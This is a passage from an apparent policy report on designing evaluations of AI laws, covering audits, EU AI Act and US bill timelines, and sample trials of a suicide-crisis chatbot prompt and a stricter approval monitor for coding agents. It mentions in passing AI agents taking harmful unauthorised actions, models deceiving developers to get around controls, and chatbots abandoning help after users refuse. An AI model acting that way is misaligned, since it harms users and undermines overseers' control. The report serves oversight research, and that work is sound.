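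The main difficulty is that a recheck needs something to measure. Two competent teams can honestly disagree about whether a model would help someone make a weapon, whereas two competent engineers who sample the same pipe should get similar numbers. Rechecks would work better on narrower claims. For example, a second team could verify that a company's monitor checks 95 percent of its agents' actions, or rerun a published test on the same version of the model.

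The trial had 42 audit firms in its first year, but only a handful of organisations can assess the most advanced models, and they need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn about a client, as in financial auditing. An assessor could stay with a developer for, say, three years, as long as the developer couldn't end the arrangement early or choose the next assessor.

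The bias may also be smaller in AI, or of a different kind. Gujarat's auditors were inventing data for low fees. Several assessors now working inside AI companies take no payment for it and care about their reputations for honesty. Random assignment would still make it safer for them to criticise a company, but it is unlikely to cut false findings by 80 percent if few are false to begin with.

Accurate reports led factories to pollute less because the regulator could cut off their electricity, as it had done to about a tenth of them in the year before the trial. If an AI regulator can't restrict a dangerous system or fine its developer, better audits might inform the public without changing what developers do.

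### Stability control, without a trial

A regulator can sometimes do without an experiment. Electronic stability control detects when a car is starting to skid and brakes individual wheels to bring it back under control. Carmakers began fitting it in the 1990s, and nobody randomised which drivers got it.

In 2004 Jennifer Dang of the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), compared cars that had the system with earlier versions of the same models that didn't. She couldn't simply count crashes, since there were different numbers of each on the road. Instead she used crashes between vehicles, which the system should affect much less, to stand in for the amount of driving:

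reduction = 1 − (S₁ ÷ M₁) ÷ (S₀ ÷ M₀)

Here S is the number of single-vehicle crashes, M is the number of multi-vehicle crashes, and 1 and 0 mark cars with and without the system. Suppose the older cars had 600 single-vehicle and 1,200 multi-vehicle crashes, and the newer ones had 260 and 800. The ratio S/M falls from 0.5 to 0.325, a 35 percent reduction.

Dang found that figure for ordinary cars and 67 percent for sport utility vehicles, which roll over more easily. Charles Farmer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, reported that year that the system cut the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash by 56 percent. A Swedish study had found larger benefits on wet and icy roads than on dry ones, as one would expect if the system was preventing skids.

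In 2005 Congress told NHTSA to write a rule to reduce rollovers. In 2007 the agency required stability control on all new cars and light trucks by the 2012 model year, and estimated that it would eventually save between 5,300 and 9,600 lives a year.

These comparisons could have been biased, for instance because people might drive a newer version of a car more carefully. But only a large bias could fully account for a large effect. If newer cars would have had 10 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes anyway, the true reduction for sport utility vehicles would be 63 percent instead of 67 (1 − 0.33 ÷ 0.9). The same bias would account for all of a measured reduction of 10 percent and almost half of a 20 percent reduction.

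Good records mattered just as much. US police report crashes in a fairly standard way, a national database covers every fatal crash on public roads, and a car's identification number shows its model and year. Researchers can also use records like these to find out that a promising technology disappoints. Antilock brakes did well on test tracks, but studies in the 1990s found little or no overall reduction in fatal crashes.

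AI regulators rarely have records of this kind. A hospital that treats someone for self-harm doesn't usually record which chatbot they used, let alone which safeguards were on. Monitors on AI agents are more promising, because companies can log which version was running when an agent deleted a customer's files. Evaluators could then adapt Dang's method by comparing the failures a monitor is supposed to prevent with failures it can't affect, such as hardware faults. Such a study could be enough to justify a rule if monitors prevented two-thirds of serious failures, but a regulator would need a trial if they prevented only a tenth.

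### The experiment a court stopped

Many US stock exchanges charge a fee to one side of a trade and pay a rebate to the other. Critics say this tempts brokers to send customers' orders wherever the broker earns most, while defenders say the rebates encourage traders to offer better prices. In December 2018 the SEC adopted a pilot to test these claims. It would have cut the maximum fee from 30 to 10 cents per 100 shares for 730 randomly chosen stocks, and banned rebates for another 730.

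Several exchanges sued, and a federal appeals court struck the pilot down before its restrictions took effect. The D.C. Circuit's *New York Stock Exchange LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2020) held that the SEC had acted without authority from Congress. The SEC had relied on its general power to make "necessary or appropriate" rules, but the court said that a rule must normally address a problem the agency has identified, and the SEC had taken no position on whether the fees did any harm. The pilot would have imposed costly restrictions on some firms to gather data that might or might not lead to a rule. It also covered only exchanges, although rival trading venues handled more than a third of trading.

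Genuine uncertainty helps to justify a control group ethically, but the SEC's neutrality counted against the agency in court. A regulator can meet both the ethical and legal demands by stating which harm it suspects and which rule it is considering, while admitting that it doesn't know how well the rule would work.

The ruling doesn't forbid experiments. The D.C. Circuit distinguished the fee pilot from a trial run of a new regulation, and from an earlier SEC experiment on the size of price steps, which followed an instruction from Congress. Sherry (2020) reports that one judge wrote in a separate opinion that the SEC can run pilots without specific authorisation, but needed to explain more fully what the problem was and how this pilot would help. Markets Media's *Transaction Fee Pilot Hits a Wall* (2020) quotes a passage, apparently from the same opinion, under which sufficiently harmful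 uncertainty could itself justify a pilot.

Regulation SHO would probably have passed the court's test, because it lifted a restriction instead of adding one and the SEC had named the changes it was considering. A US agency that required audits of three randomly chosen AI developers out of six would have a much weaker legal case. The audited companies would bear costs that their direct competitors escaped, and they could afford good lawyers to challenge the requirement. Applying a rule to every developer, but starting at different times in a random order, should be easier to defend, since the agency would already have decided that the rule was justified.

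The safest legal basis for such an experiment is a law that explicitly lets the regulator treat similar companies differently for a limited time to test a measure. Explicit permission has become more important in the United States since 2024, when the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. Other countries' courts may give regulators more freedom.

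Stopping the pilot protected the exchanges from lower fees only temporarily. In September 2024 the SEC adopted the same limit of 10 cents per 100 shares as an ordinary rule for all stocks priced at a dollar or more. The SEC didn't need to run an experiment first, and because the rule covers all these stocks, there is no control group for measuring whether the change helped investors.

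## Writing evaluation into AI law

Regulators can run only the experiments that the law allows, as the ruling against the SEC's fee pilot showed, so how legislators draft a law determines much of what a study can later find out. Seven features of a law make it easier for later findings to change it.

| Feature | What a researcher gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline period | Outcomes from before the duty | Companies comply early, or nobody collects the data |
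| Staged start dates | A comparison group that is still waiting | Companies switch everywhere on the first date |
| Duty to report comparable data | Figures that can be pooled across companies | A narrow definition leaves out important cases |
| Power to run pilots | Random assignment | The pilot is too short, or a court stops it |
| Funding for evaluation | Several years of follow-up | The money runs out halfway |
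| Review date | A known deadline for results | The review comes before the results |
| Expiry date | Lawmakers have to decide again | A good rule lapses because of political deadlock |

### The wait before Europe's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act places some of its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. High-risk systems include AI used for purposes listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, and AI that helps keep regulated products such as medical devices safe. According to the unofficial guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties by 16 months for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for products, to 2 August 2028.

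As of early December 2026, evaluators have almost a year to measure how hiring software performs before the duties apply, and about 20 months for medical devices. They could, for example, run the same invented applications through recruitment tools every month and record how often equally qualified candidates get different scores. Hiring varies with the seasons, so the baseline should cover a full year, which means starting immediately.

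The baseline won't be perfect, because the duties for listed uses were originally due in August 2026 and some companies had probably begun to comply before the postponement. Evaluators need to record what each company had already changed.

For eight months, the rules will cover hiring software but not medical devices. These staggered start dates offer a poor comparison because the two have so little in common that there is no reason to expect parallel trends. Starting the duties for hiring software earlier in some randomly chosen member states would have given a better comparison, unless companies had changed their products across Europe as soon as the duties began in the first states.

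The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its duties begin on 2 December 2027, until their makers significantly change the design. Researchers could therefore also compare systems launched just before that date with those launched just after. But companies choose their launch dates, and those that have done the least safety work gain the most from launching before the deadline, so researchers should check for a rush of launches in November.

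Companies also don't yet know exactly which duties will apply to products. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit some of those duties where product safety law already gives equal or better protection. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. Researchers may therefore have only a year to choose outcomes that match the final duties and collect baseline data on those outcomes.

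### Reports that mean the same thing

Article 72 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its life. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, such as deaths, to national authorities, normally within 15 days and sooner in the worst cases. Both articles cover only high-risk systems, so they won't supply a baseline unless companies start collecting data early.

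The monitoring under Article 72 is meant to help a company check that its own system still complies. Two makers of hiring software could meet this requirement with measurements that can't be combined, such as complaints per 1,000 applicants and the number of decisions that employers overturned. A common template could solve this problem, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing a binding template for monitoring plans with guidance.

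A reporting duty designed for evaluation would specify what counts as an incident, which version of the system was running, and how many people used it or how many tasks it did. It would also start before the safeguard takes effect. US states have ended up with roughly this order for frontier AI, the most advanced models. As Tam explains in *United States*, California has required large developers to report critical incidents since January 2026, while Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Regulators could then have two years of incident reports from before the audits.

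*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. If they do, the period without audits will last one year instead of two. New York's frontier law also starts in January 2027, which makes it harder to attribute any later change to the audits.

A narrow definition of an incident can exclude the event that prompted the law. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would make companies report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing.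 The break-in began during a test of a model OpenAI hadn't released.

### Permission and money

The AI Act allows companies to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before selling them, for up to six months, extendable once by another six. This is long enough to learn whether nurses understand a warning, but not whether patients are healthier three years later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed wider use of such testing. It also proposed an EU-level sandbox, starting in 2028, in which companies could try out new systems under a regulator's supervision.

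These arrangements help improve a product, but testing a legal duty means applying it to some companies or users before others. A law could allow this for up to three years if the regulator chooses the order at random, publishes its plan beforehand and keeps a minimum level of protection for everyone.

Funding needs a similar commitment. The Great American AI Act, a draft House bill from June 2026, would authorise $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Two percent of that would pay for one trial a year at about the cost of the $1.9 million biology trial.

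An authorisation from Congress only permits spending. Congress usually has to vote on the money again every year, so a five-year study could lose its funding in year three. Congress could avoid this by providing the full amount at the start, or by charging developers a fee that goes into a fund the developers don't control. A fee is less exposed to budget cuts, but companies that dislike a finding could lobby to reduce the fee.

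Someone also has to be responsible for the study. The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 already requires large US agencies to appoint an evaluation officer and publish multi-year research plans. These agencies include the Commerce Department, where the main federal AI bills would put a new regulator, so Congress could assign the study to the department's existing evaluation officer.

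### Reviews that come too early

*Article 112* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires a yearly check of the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. It also requires a report by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, on the categories of high-risk use, the transparency rules and the system of supervision. The first review of the whole Act is due by 2 August 2029, with further reviews every four years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

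Lawmakers chose the review dates when they expected the high-risk duties to start in 2026 and 2027. Unless the review dates move too, the early reports will have very little evidence to draw on.

| Report due | Months since duties began for listed uses | Months since duties began for products |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2028 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 August 2029 | 20 | 12 |
| 2 August 2032 | 56 | 48 |
| 2 August 2033 | 68 | 60 |

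The Commission will need several months to analyse data and write each report, so the usable periods are shorter still. If that work took six months, the first full review would cover only half a year of the rules for medical devices. Australia's review of its age limit has a similar problem, because it is due before the final survey results.

The reports may also focus on the wrong things. Under the 2024 text, the Commission must pay particular attention in the 2028 report to national authorities' resources, penalties, technical standards and the number of companies entering the market. None of these would show whether fewer people were wrongly refused a job or a loan. But the Commission must consider AI's effects on health, safety and fundamental rights when it proposes amendments, so it has good reason to commission outcome studies well before 2029.

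The European Commission can amend the Act's list of high-risk uses itself through a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers the law gives it. Changing the Act's duties would generally take new legislation. A study showing that a type of software belongs on the list could therefore have an effect sooner than one showing that a duty doesn't work.

### Rules that expire

A review date requires somebody to write a report, but the rule stays in force if nobody acts on the report. An expiry date ends the rule unless lawmakers renew it, which gives supporters and opponents a reason to look at the evidence at the same time.

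A rule with an expiry date can lapse for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies legal protection when they shared information about cyber threats. It had broad support, but it lapsed on September 30, 2025 because Congress hadn't passed an extension. Congress revived it about six weeks later. If a duty to monitor AI agents lapsed like this, companies might switch their monitors off, leaving an unplanned gap in a long study. Companies that expect a rule to expire may also spend as little as possible on compliance, which would make the rule look less effective than a permanent one.

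Lawmakers could set the rule's expiry date a year after the final results are due, and allow one automatic extension if the results are late. Allowing only one would prevent a regulator that likes the rule from keeping it in force by never finishing the study.

The effect of an expiry date also depends on what expires. The draft Great American AI Act would for three years override state laws on developing AI models (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Congress would then have to reconsider the override, but it would have less evidence about what should replace it, because states could not have tried out different rules on model development in the meantime.

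### Three bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills on frontier AI as of December 4, 2026. None is law.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act dates from July. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on November 19, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no new bill text had followed.
- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft. When its sponsors released the outline in November, they were still asking experts for comments, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).
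- Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, as Targeted News Service records.

A new Congress begins in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats will then control Congress and may get help from some Republicans, but that President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. Reintroducing the bills at least gives the sponsors a chance to add clauses on evaluation.

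All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Those tests would not show whether the law itself reduces harm, so Congress would need a separate study.

Under the MONITOR Act, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Evaluators couldn't compare the harm caused by approved and refused models, since refused models would have no users. But they could check whether approved models that did worse in the approval tests caused more incidents after release. If not, the regulator would need better tests.

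The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow CAISI to limit how fast the companies' models improve. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. Hashim calls this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. A reporting duty is much quicker to set up than a team of embedded evaluators, so Congress could start the bill's incident reports immediately and give evaluators 18 months of baseline data.

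The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, gives the most detailed public account of the data and review clauses in the July version of the bill. Large developers would undergo a yearly audit and publish a redacted report. They would also have to report critical safety incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Many such cases would be near misses.

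The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety measures. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether these organisations were independent of the industry. The summary does not mention a study of whether the audits reduce harm, funding for one, or an expiry date for the Act as a whole.

The July version would also make it hard to act on some findings. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and lets the regulator raise that threshold but not lower it. If a study found that smaller models were causing serious harm, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to make sure they can update thresholds over time, and replace the metric itself if necessary.

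In one respect, the revised FRONTIER Act may be better for researchers than the July version, which would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits or incident reports. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. States could therefore exceed the federal minimum, and researchers could compare them with states that don't. The comparison would be less informative if companies applied the strictest rule everywhere, as they may with state chatbot laws.

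### Acting before the evidence is in

Even a law with all seven features takes years to produce results, and researchers disagree about what governments should do in the meantime. Rishi Bommasani and 19 other scholars argued in *Science* in 2025 that policy should speed up the production of evidence. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani says the aim is to avoid paralysis when high-quality evidence is lacking. The group's proposals include more disclosure by companies, outside testing before release and legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith.

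Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned the same year that demanding a high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for decades. AI companies could do the same, and they also hold much of the evidence.

The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Casper and colleagues also want the first AI rules to help people find and study risks, and Bommasani accepts that calls for evidence have been used to block regulation. The harder question is when a government may restrict a product without proof that it causes harm.

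Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, suggest that the evidence required of a company should depend on what it claims for its product. They focus on harms that build up over many conversations, as when a chatbot keeps agreeing with a lonely user's suspicions about friends. A company that offers a tool for an isolated task would need less evidence than one that offers a permanent personal adviser. Governments could test reversible safeguards while researchers gather stronger evidence, but would need better evidence of likely harm before imposing more restrictive measures.

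Suppose a regulator is considering a reversible safeguard, an offer to connect suicidal users to a counsellor. Experts give it a 40 percent chance of preventing 300 cases of self-harm a year, a 10 percent chance of causing 100, and a 50 percent chance of doing nothing. On average it would prevent

0.4 × 300 − 0.1 × 100 = 110 cases a year

Waiting three years for proof would mean 330 more cases on average. If the regulator instead introduced the safeguard over one year in random order, the average user would wait six months, and there would be about 55 more cases. The regulator would also learn whether the safeguard works, and could drop it if it backfires.

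All three positions support this plan, so demanding proof first is very hard to defend here. Those who want faster evidence get a trial, those who fear delay get a rule within a year, and Li and colleagues recommend testing such safeguards.

Some safeguards are harder to reverse than they look. If a company that checks users' ages leaks their identity documents, repealing the age check won't recover them. Li and colleagues warn that detecting harmful patterns in conversations can itself require sensitive histories. Regulators should therefore ask for more evidence to approve a safeguard that collects new personal data than to approve a helpline message.

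The three positions differ more when the harm is irreversible. Suppose a developer wants to release a model for anyone to download, which can't be undone, and some experts think the model could help novices make a dangerous virus. Faster evidence helps only if it arrives before release, so quick tests would be more useful than a two-year trial. The warning from Casper and colleagues is most persuasive here, because a government that insisted on observed harm would have to wait for an outbreak before acting. But the warning doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

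The approach of Li and colleagues would require strong evidence from both the company and the regulator. The company would need it because the claim that a model is safe for anyone to use forever is very broad, and the regulator would need it because blocking a release is restrictive. But their paper deals with gradual harms from everyday use, so its rule about restrictions needs adjusting for a release that nobody can undo. A regulator can lift a short hold on the release, so the hold should need less evidence than a permanent ban.

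How much less depends on the stakes. A hold is worth its cost if

p > C ÷ (q × H)

where p is the probability that the model is dangerous, C is the cost of the hold, q is the chance that testers find the danger during the hold, and H is the damage that releasing a dangerous model would do. If a 90-day hold costs $100 million, testers have an even chance of finding the danger, and the damage would be $10 billion, the hold is justified if p is above 2 percent. A regulator that insisted on being 95 percent sure would let through models that were probably dangerous.

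The same calculation shows when to stop holding back a release. Suppose experts start with a p of 5 percent. If testers find nothing in the first 90 days, p falls to 2.6 percent, which justifies a second hold. If they find nothing again, p falls to 1.3 percent, and the regulator should allow the release. The emergency orders in the July version of the FRONTIER Act could work this way. Final orders expire after 90 days, and the Commerce Secretary can renew one only on a new finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

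The result depends heavily on the damage estimate. If H were $1 trillion instead of $10 billion, the threshold would fall to 0.02 percent, and the regulator could justify nine holds in a row, lasting more than two years in total, even if testers found nothing. A regulator could defend almost any delay by choosing a large enough estimate. The FRONTIER summary says that each order must state its basis, and Congress could require that statement to include the probability, damage and cost estimates so that outsiders can challenge them.

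## A worked five-year study design

The two protocols below are illustrations, and no company or regulator has agreed to run either. The first tests a prompt that encourages chatbot users in a suicidal crisis to contact someone they trust. The second tests a stricter monitor on AI agents that write and run code. Any figure without a named source is an assumption.

### How many users are in crisis

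In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This still seems to be the best public figure, and NPR was relying on it in September 2026. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. At the same rate, about 1.35 million people a week would show these signs.

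OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the estimate a lot. The estimate also depends on the definition. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, ran a classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations to find those about mental health, a much broader category than suicidal planning. The share was 0.21 percent when they counted only real people explicitly seeking help, and 4.90 percent when they included every conversation that touched on the subject. Human reviewers agreed with only 67 percent of the classifier's positive results. A trial therefore has to define a crisis in advance and use the same classifier throughout to decide who enters.

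None of these figures shows how many flagged users later hurt themselves. The best guide is *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022), a trial of 18,882 American outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a depression questionnaire. Over 18 months, 3.27 percent of those who received only usual care harmed themselves, according to health and death records.

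The trial also shows that an intervention based on treatments that worked elsewhere can cause harm. It tested two such programmes, delivered mainly through online messages. Regular outreach by a care manager made no detectable difference to the risk of self-harm. Online training in skills for coping with strong emotions raised that risk by 29 percent (97.5 percent confidence interval, 2 to 64 percent).

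### First protocol: a prompt to contact someone you trust

In an invented country, the law already makes chatbots refer suicidal users to a crisis service. By 30 June 2032 the regulator must recommend whether to require the new prompt as well.

Everyone in the trial keeps the protections they have now, including the helpline number and the chatbot's refusal to describe methods of suicide. In the treatment group, the chatbot also asks flagged users whether they could contact someone they trust, and offers to help write the message. If they decline, it asks once what is holding them back, responds to the answer and repeats the offer.

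The prompt differs from the existing Trusted Contact feature, which stays available to both groups. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the person a user names has a week to accept, and that trained staff review each case before the company sends an alert. The prompt needs no advance setup, and the company never contacts anyone itself.

There are good reasons to plan for users refusing help. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. Every chatbot recommended outside help when the simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, but eight stopped recommending it after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. Only 2 percent of the replies urging users to seek help included a question about what was stopping them.

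It is uncertain whether asking would help. In the Koko trial, answering people's worries made them more likely to report using a crisis service. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, tried a similar approach on a Dutch helpline's website, with people who had severe suicidal thoughts but were reluctant to call. Among those who finished, 33.1 percent of people given a tailored message clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7 percent of those given standard advice. The difference could easily be due to chance, and more than a third of participants left before the end. A control group is easier to justify when the evidence is this mixed and a similar trial found harm.

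#### Who takes part

The trial covers adults whom the classifier flags for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It leaves out under-18s because some already have a stronger form of the same protection. Parents with linked accounts can receive alerts about possible self-harm, according to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026).

The country has 50 million adult users, so OpenAI's rate implies about 75,000 flagged users in a typical week. The number of distinct users flagged in a year could range from 75,000, if the classifier flagged the same people every week, to 3.9 million, if it never flagged anyone twice. The protocol assumes one million.

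During 2027 the company invites these million people to join a panel whose members let a research centre link their accounts to hospital and death records. It waits at least a month after a person's latest flagged conversation, to avoid asking anyone in the middle of a crisis. It also invites nine million other adults, so that an invitation reveals almost nothing about a person's chats. If one in five of the original million agrees, and the classifier flags half of those again in 2028 or 2029, 100,000 people will enter the trial. Some of the other nine million will enter too, but the planned sample size doesn't include them.

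A computer randomly assigns each person to a group when they join the panel. The assignment has no effect until the classifier next flags them, so the prompt can't influence who enters the trial.

For the first three months of 2028, the company also randomises flagged adults outside the panel, except those who have opted out. Evaluators compare how often people in each group use the helpline link or write to someone, to check whether panel members respond to the prompt the same way as everyone else.

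#### The main outcome and the sample size

The main outcome is a suicide, or self-harm that a hospital treats, within 18 months of a person entering the trial.

The outpatient trial suggests a rate of 3.27 percent. If a third of the classifier's flags are false alarms and those people have almost no risk, the rate falls to about 2.2 percent. The protocol rounds this down to 2 percent and aims to detect a 15 percent reduction, to 1.7 percent. The earlier sample-size formula, with 90 percent power, gives

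n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.017 × 0.983] ÷ 0.003² ≈ 42,400

| Step | Assumption | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Basic calculation | Risk falls from 2% to 1.7%, 0.05 threshold, 90% power | 42,400 |
| Five checks of the data | 3% more people | 43,700 |
| Missing records | One person in eight | 50,000 |

The allowance for missing records assumes that the country has national hospital records. The outpatient trial's protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016), projected that the trial would lose track of about a quarter of patients over 18 months as they left their health plans. With losses that high, the chatbot trial would need about 58,000 people per group.

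If the prompt works as well as the protocol assumes, evaluators will record about 1,620 cases of self-harm. In the outpatient trial, 45 of the 540 cases were suicides, and at that rate about 135 of the 1,620 would be. The planned trial can therefore show whether the prompt reduces self-harm overall, but is too small to show a moderate effect on suicide alone.

#### When the model changes

Both groups switch to a new model on the same day, one of two dates each year. Before each switch, outside evaluators run scripted crises through the actual app, including some in which the user refuses help several times. If the prompt appears in fewer than 95 percent of these conversations, or the new model is worse at referring users to a helpline, panel members stay on the old model for up to 60 days while the company fixes the problem. If the fix fails, an independent committee decides whether to pause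 the trial.

The study includes refusal tests because an update can weaken the protection that everyone is supposed to keep. Nepal and colleagues compared five pairs of consecutive model versions, and in every pair the newer version stopped recommending outside help sooner. For the two OpenAI pairs, the average number of refusals before it stopped fell by about half. The researchers don't know why. They also tested the models without the extra instructions and safety layers that a company's app may add.

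#### Checks, reports and publication

The independent committee compares the groups each time hospitals and death registers have recorded about 320 more cases. Since records can arrive three months late, the first check will probably be in spring 2029.

The trial uses the O'Brien–Fleming thresholds described earlier to decide whether to stop early for benefit. At the first check, it would stop if the treatment group had 119 or fewer of the 320 cases. Simon and colleagues planned no early stop for benefit, partly because ending their trial would have returned everyone to usual care. A chatbot company could instead switch the prompt on for everyone, so stopping early would help people.

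The committee suspends the prompt if the evidence of harm passes the ordinary 0.05 threshold at any check. At the first check, this means 178 or more cases in the treatment group. The rule would wrongly suspend a harmless prompt about 7 percent of the time. A threshold of 0.01 would cause fewer false alarms, but it would have missed the harm in the outpatient trial, which had 206 cases in the skills training group and 162 in usual care.

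A university team analyses the data and publishes the results whatever they are. The company pays into a fund it doesn't control and has 30 days to point out errors or confidential details, but it can't block or delay publication. Other researchers can rerun the analysis inside the research centre's secure system.

| Year | Work | Public report in December |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Ethics approval, registration, invitations to the panel | Full protocol and share of people who agreed |
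| 2028 | Trial begins, three-month comparison outside the panel | Responses to the prompt inside and outside the panel |
| 2029 | Last people enter, first two checks | Numbers enrolled and all model changes |
| 2030 | Follow-up, third and fourth checks | Missing records and all model changes |
| 2031 | Follow-up ends in June, last records arrive by October | Final results |

The reports for 2029 and 2030 don't compare self-harm between the groups unless the committee has stopped the trial. The final report comes out six months before the regulator's deadline.

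#### What each result would mean

The final estimate will have a margin of error of about 0.19 percentage points either way. The regulator commits in 2027 to the following rule:

- A fall in self-harm of at least 0.19 points supports a mandate, because the confidence interval then excludes zero. Panel surveys must also show no pattern of serious harm from the people users contacted, such as violence.
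- A fall of 0.11 points or less, or any rise, counts against a mandate, because the interval then excludes the 0.3-point fall that the trial was looking for.
- Anything in between is inconclusive. The prompt stays voluntary, and the regulator pays for a second trial at another company.

| True effect of the prompt | Supports a mandate | Inconclusive | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 2% | 11% | 87% |
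| Self-harm falls by 0.15 points | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Self-harm falls by 0.3 points | 90% | 8% | 2% |

The rule works well if the prompt has no effect or achieves the full 15 percent reduction, but its result is close to random if the true reduction is half that size.

### Second protocol: a stricter monitor on coding agents

A hypothetical developer sells coding agents to businesses. All its customers have a standard monitor that records what the agents do and blocks the most dangerous actions. A stricter version also makes an agent wait for a person's approval before it deletes data, changes access rights or uses a password from outside its task. A regulator must decide whether to require the stricter version.

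The developer randomises client companies instead of individual projects because agents that share code and messages can copy each other's tricks, as Vaid's network experiments showed. Staff could also move awkward jobs to projects without the stricter monitor.

The main outcome is the share of software projects in which an agent takes at least one harmful, unauthorised action within 12 months. Suppose this happens in 4 percent of projects with the standard monitor and 3 percent with the stricter one. If projects were independent, the trial would need

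n = 10.5 × [0.04 × 0.96 + 0.03 × 0.97] ÷ 0.01² ≈ 7,100 projects per group

Projects in the same company aren't independent, because they share staff, habits and security rules. The protocol samples 200 projects from each company and assumes a correlation of 0.02 between them, which means a typical company's rate of harmful actions is about 2.8 percentage points above or below the average. Correcting for this correlation multiplies the required sample by 1 + 199 × 0.02, or about 5, so each group needs about 35,300 projects from 177 companies. If 15 percent of companies drop out, the developer has to recruit about 210 per group, or 420 in total.

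| Correlation within companies | Companies per group, 200 projects each | Companies per group, 2,000 projects each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 107 | 75 |
| 0.02 | 177 | 146 |
| 0.05 | 389 | 359 |

A wrong guess about the correlation could ruin the trial, so the developer estimates it from a year of logs before assigning customers to groups. The trial excludes customers with fewer than 200 projects, so its results apply only to larger ones.

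Several other choices differ from the first protocol.

| Choice | Crisis prompt | Agent monitor | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Each panel member | Client company, with notice to its staff | The data are business logs, not health records |
| Who identifies harm | Hospitals and death registers | Outside reviewers who don't know the company's group | The stricter monitor would record more incidents |
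| Follow-up | 18 months | 12 months | Logs usually show damage sooner than health records do |
| New models | Same groups for the whole trial | New random assignment every year | The monitor's effect depends more on what the model can do |
| Main cost | Annoyance, unhelpful contacts | Delayed work | People must approve many harmless actions |

After a year of preparation, the developer can run four one-year rounds. One company in five keeps its first assignment for all four rounds, which lets evaluators see whether staff gradually start approving requests without reading them. This would appear in the logs as approvals that take only a second or two.

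The decision rule has to include the time engineers spend waiting for approvals. The margin of error in each round is about 0.6 percentage points. A fall of at least 0.6 points supports a mandate if waiting takes less than 2 percent of engineers' working time. A fall of 0.4 points or less counts against a mandate, and so does waiting that takes 2 percent or more. Any other result is inconclusive. If the rounds disagree, the regulator gives most weight to the latest, because the models tested in it are closest to those a rule would cover.

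### Where each design is weakest

The crisis trial depends on people agreeing to link their medical records. In Australia's age limit study, only about 7 percent of families had done so by the first report. At that rate, 35,000 people would enter the trial instead of 100,000, and it could reliably detect a fall in self-harm only if the fall was 25 percent or more.

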